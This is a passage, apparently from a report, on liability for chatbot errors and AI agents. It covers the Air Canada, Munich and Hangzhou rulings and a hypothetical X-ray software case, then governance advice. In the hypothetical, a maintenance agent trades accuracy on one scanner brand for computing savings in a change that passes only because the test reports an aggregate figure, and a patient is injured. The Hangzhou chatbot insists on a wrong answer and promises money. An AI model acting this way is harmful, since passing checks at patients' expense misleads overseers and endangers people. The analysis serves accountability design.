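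Moffatt won C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, which required it to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms protected it, but lost that argument because it never supplied them. It offered no evidence of the correct fare either, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

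The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model, because Air Canada gave no information about how it worked. An automatic maintenance test that compared the chatbot's answers with current policy could have found the contradiction between the chatbot and the page before a customer did.

On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, similarly held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. A summary had wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google lost the legal protection that search engines have for other people's material. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling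 declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) relates the ruling to an old dispute over whether an internet company is more like a phone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, or a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints.

The Munich court granted an interim injunction (an order to stop), so the case was more about authority over the output than compensation for harm. Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

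A Chinese user had less success suing over a chatbot's wrong information. The chatbot insisted it was right, promised ¥100,000 if it was mistaken and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which dismissed the user's claim in January 2026. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and the judgment is final. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court treated the output as a service, so the user had to show fault and harm.

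Both this decision and Moffatt depended on fault, although the outcomes differed. Moffatt showed that the airline had been careless and that the wrong answer had cost a definite sum. The Hangzhou user could not prove enough to win. A court may therefore hold a company responsible for its chatbot's mistakes, but not every mistake will lead to compensation.

### One harm and five parties

Suppose a European hospital uses the X-ray software from the earlier example, which moves X-rays with suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the radiologist's queue. The software's provider built it on a supplier's image model. Another vendor's agent maintains the software, and one of the provider's engineers approves several hundred of the agent's changes a day. The new liability rules apply to the software.

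To save computing time, the agent simplifies the way the software adjusts brightness. On one brand of scanner, the share of collapsed lungs that the software finds falls from 93% to 70%. Only 5% of the collapsed lungs appear on that brand's scans, so the overall figure falls only from 94% to about 92.9%. The change passes because this is above the 90% minimum. A week later, the software fails to flag a patient's collapsed lung. The X-ray waits four hours, and the patient suffers lasting injury.

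| Party | What it could have done | Records it holds | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Probably nothing, because its model didn't change | Model versions and update notices | Liable only if its model was defective and contributed to the harm |
| Provider | Test each scanner brand; reduce the engineer's workload | Change record, test results, approvals | Liable as manufacturer, without proof of fault |
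| Hospital (deployer) | Limit the wait for unflagged X-rays; notice that one scanner produced fewer alerts | X-rays, queue times, patient's file | Negligence under national law |
| Agent's vendor | Make the agent test subgroups by default | Agent's logs, instructions and version | Possibly liable as maker of a defective component; contract claims from the provider |
| Employee | Reject the change, if the test report had shown the fall | Perhaps a few messages | Mainly a matter of employment law and national negligence law |

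The patient would probably sue the provider. No detector finds every collapsed lung, so one missed case doesn't prove a defect. But courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and a 23-point fall on one brand is strong evidence. If the provider refused to disclose its results by brand, the court would presume a defect. The provider could not blame the agent for the update, because it had authorised the agent to make changes.

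The vendor's liability is less certain. The Directive treats updates as components, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product. If the vendor runs the agent and delivers finished updates, a court might well treat the vendor as the component's maker. But the provider is arguably the maker if it runs the agent on its own servers with its own instructions, because it is then using a purchased tool to make the update.

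The hospital didn't modify the software, so it isn't a manufacturer. It may still have been negligent if it let unflagged X-rays wait for hours, since it knew the software missed some cases. Such negligence wouldn't reduce what the provider owes the patient, although the provider might recover part of the money from the hospital.

The engineer had the least influence over the outcome but is the only person whose name appears beside the change. The test report gave one overall figure, which was within the limit. Disciplining the engineer would not add the missing test, so the next change could do the same harm.

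In California, the patient would have to prove negligence or another ground for the claim. None of the defendants could argue that the agent had acted autonomously, but each could argue that the others were at fault.

### What contracts can shift

Companies can agree in advance how to divide the cost among themselves. Suppose the patient's damages come to €600,000 and the vendor's contract caps its liability to the provider at €100,000. The provider pays the patient in full, recovers €100,000 from the vendor and bears the other €500,000. A careful provider would compare this €500,000 exposure with its insurance before permitting the agent to release updates.

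The limit doesn't bind the patient, because the European Union forbids contracts and national laws from restricting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Parties liable for the same harm are each liable for all of it, so if the provider went bankrupt and a court held the vendor liable as a component maker, the patient could claim the whole €600,000 from the vendor.

Small software firms get some protection, because a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree not to claim the money back from them. For larger suppliers, how far such an agreement is valid depends on national law.

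Contracts have more effect where the Directive doesn't apply. A bank and a business customer may be able to agree that the customer bears an agent's trading losses, as JPMorgan's clients do. Consumer law often restricts such terms, and a company that relies on one has to produce it, as Air Canada found. A contract with a vendor doesn't relieve the provider of its duties under the AI Act.

### What an organisation needs in order to answer

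Every system should have a named owner who can halt releases, order a rollback and suspend the agent without asking anyone else. The owner needs a deputy with the same powers for nights and holidays. This job is different from approving individual changes. An owner who has never read a particular change can still answer for the workload, the tests and the decision to let an agent release changes, which were the real causes in both hypothetical cases.

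The change record should contain enough for someone else to reconstruct the decision, including the agent's version, instructions and permissions, its failed attempts and what the approver saw on screen. This would be difficult with NetEase's records, which don't reliably connect releases with the experiments behind them. The AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, but an injured person may be able to claim for ten years or more. Keeping everything that long could conflict with privacy law, but a company can keep model versions, test results and approvals for the full period and delete most personal data sooner.

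Giving each agent its own account, recommended earlier to limit its permissions, also keeps the change record accurate. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the log lists the engineer as the author of changes they may never have seen, and the engineer is likely to be blamed first. Separate accounts also let the owner suspend one agent without locking out a person. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives agents their own identities and lets a company assign each one a human sponsor who is accountable for it. A sponsor without the power to stop the agent would be blamed for harm they could not prevent.

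An incident procedure assigns roles in advance. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a procedure in which one person commands the response, others change the system, and others handle communication and planning. This prevents engineers from making conflicting repairs. If customers are harmed, the company also needs someone to preserve the evidence, find the people affected and decide on compensation. Neither the person who approved the change nor the manager who set that person's workload should lead the later investigation.

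Contracts with suppliers should require notice before a model or agent changes, a version number for every release, and access to logs after an incident. The vendor in the X-ray case holds the only full record of why its agent simplified the brightness adjustment. If the provider had no right to see that record, it would owe the patient compensation for a change it couldn't explain.

Published examples mostly concern approval. Amazon's rules for critical retail systems and Meta's for its advertising agent, both described earlier, specify who must approve a change. Neither company's account states who would explain a harmful change to the people affected or who would compensate them.

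A company can test its accountability arrangements by picking a random change from last month and asking the owner to establish, within a day, who or what made it, who could have stopped it, why it passed the checks, and who would be liable if it had harmed someone.
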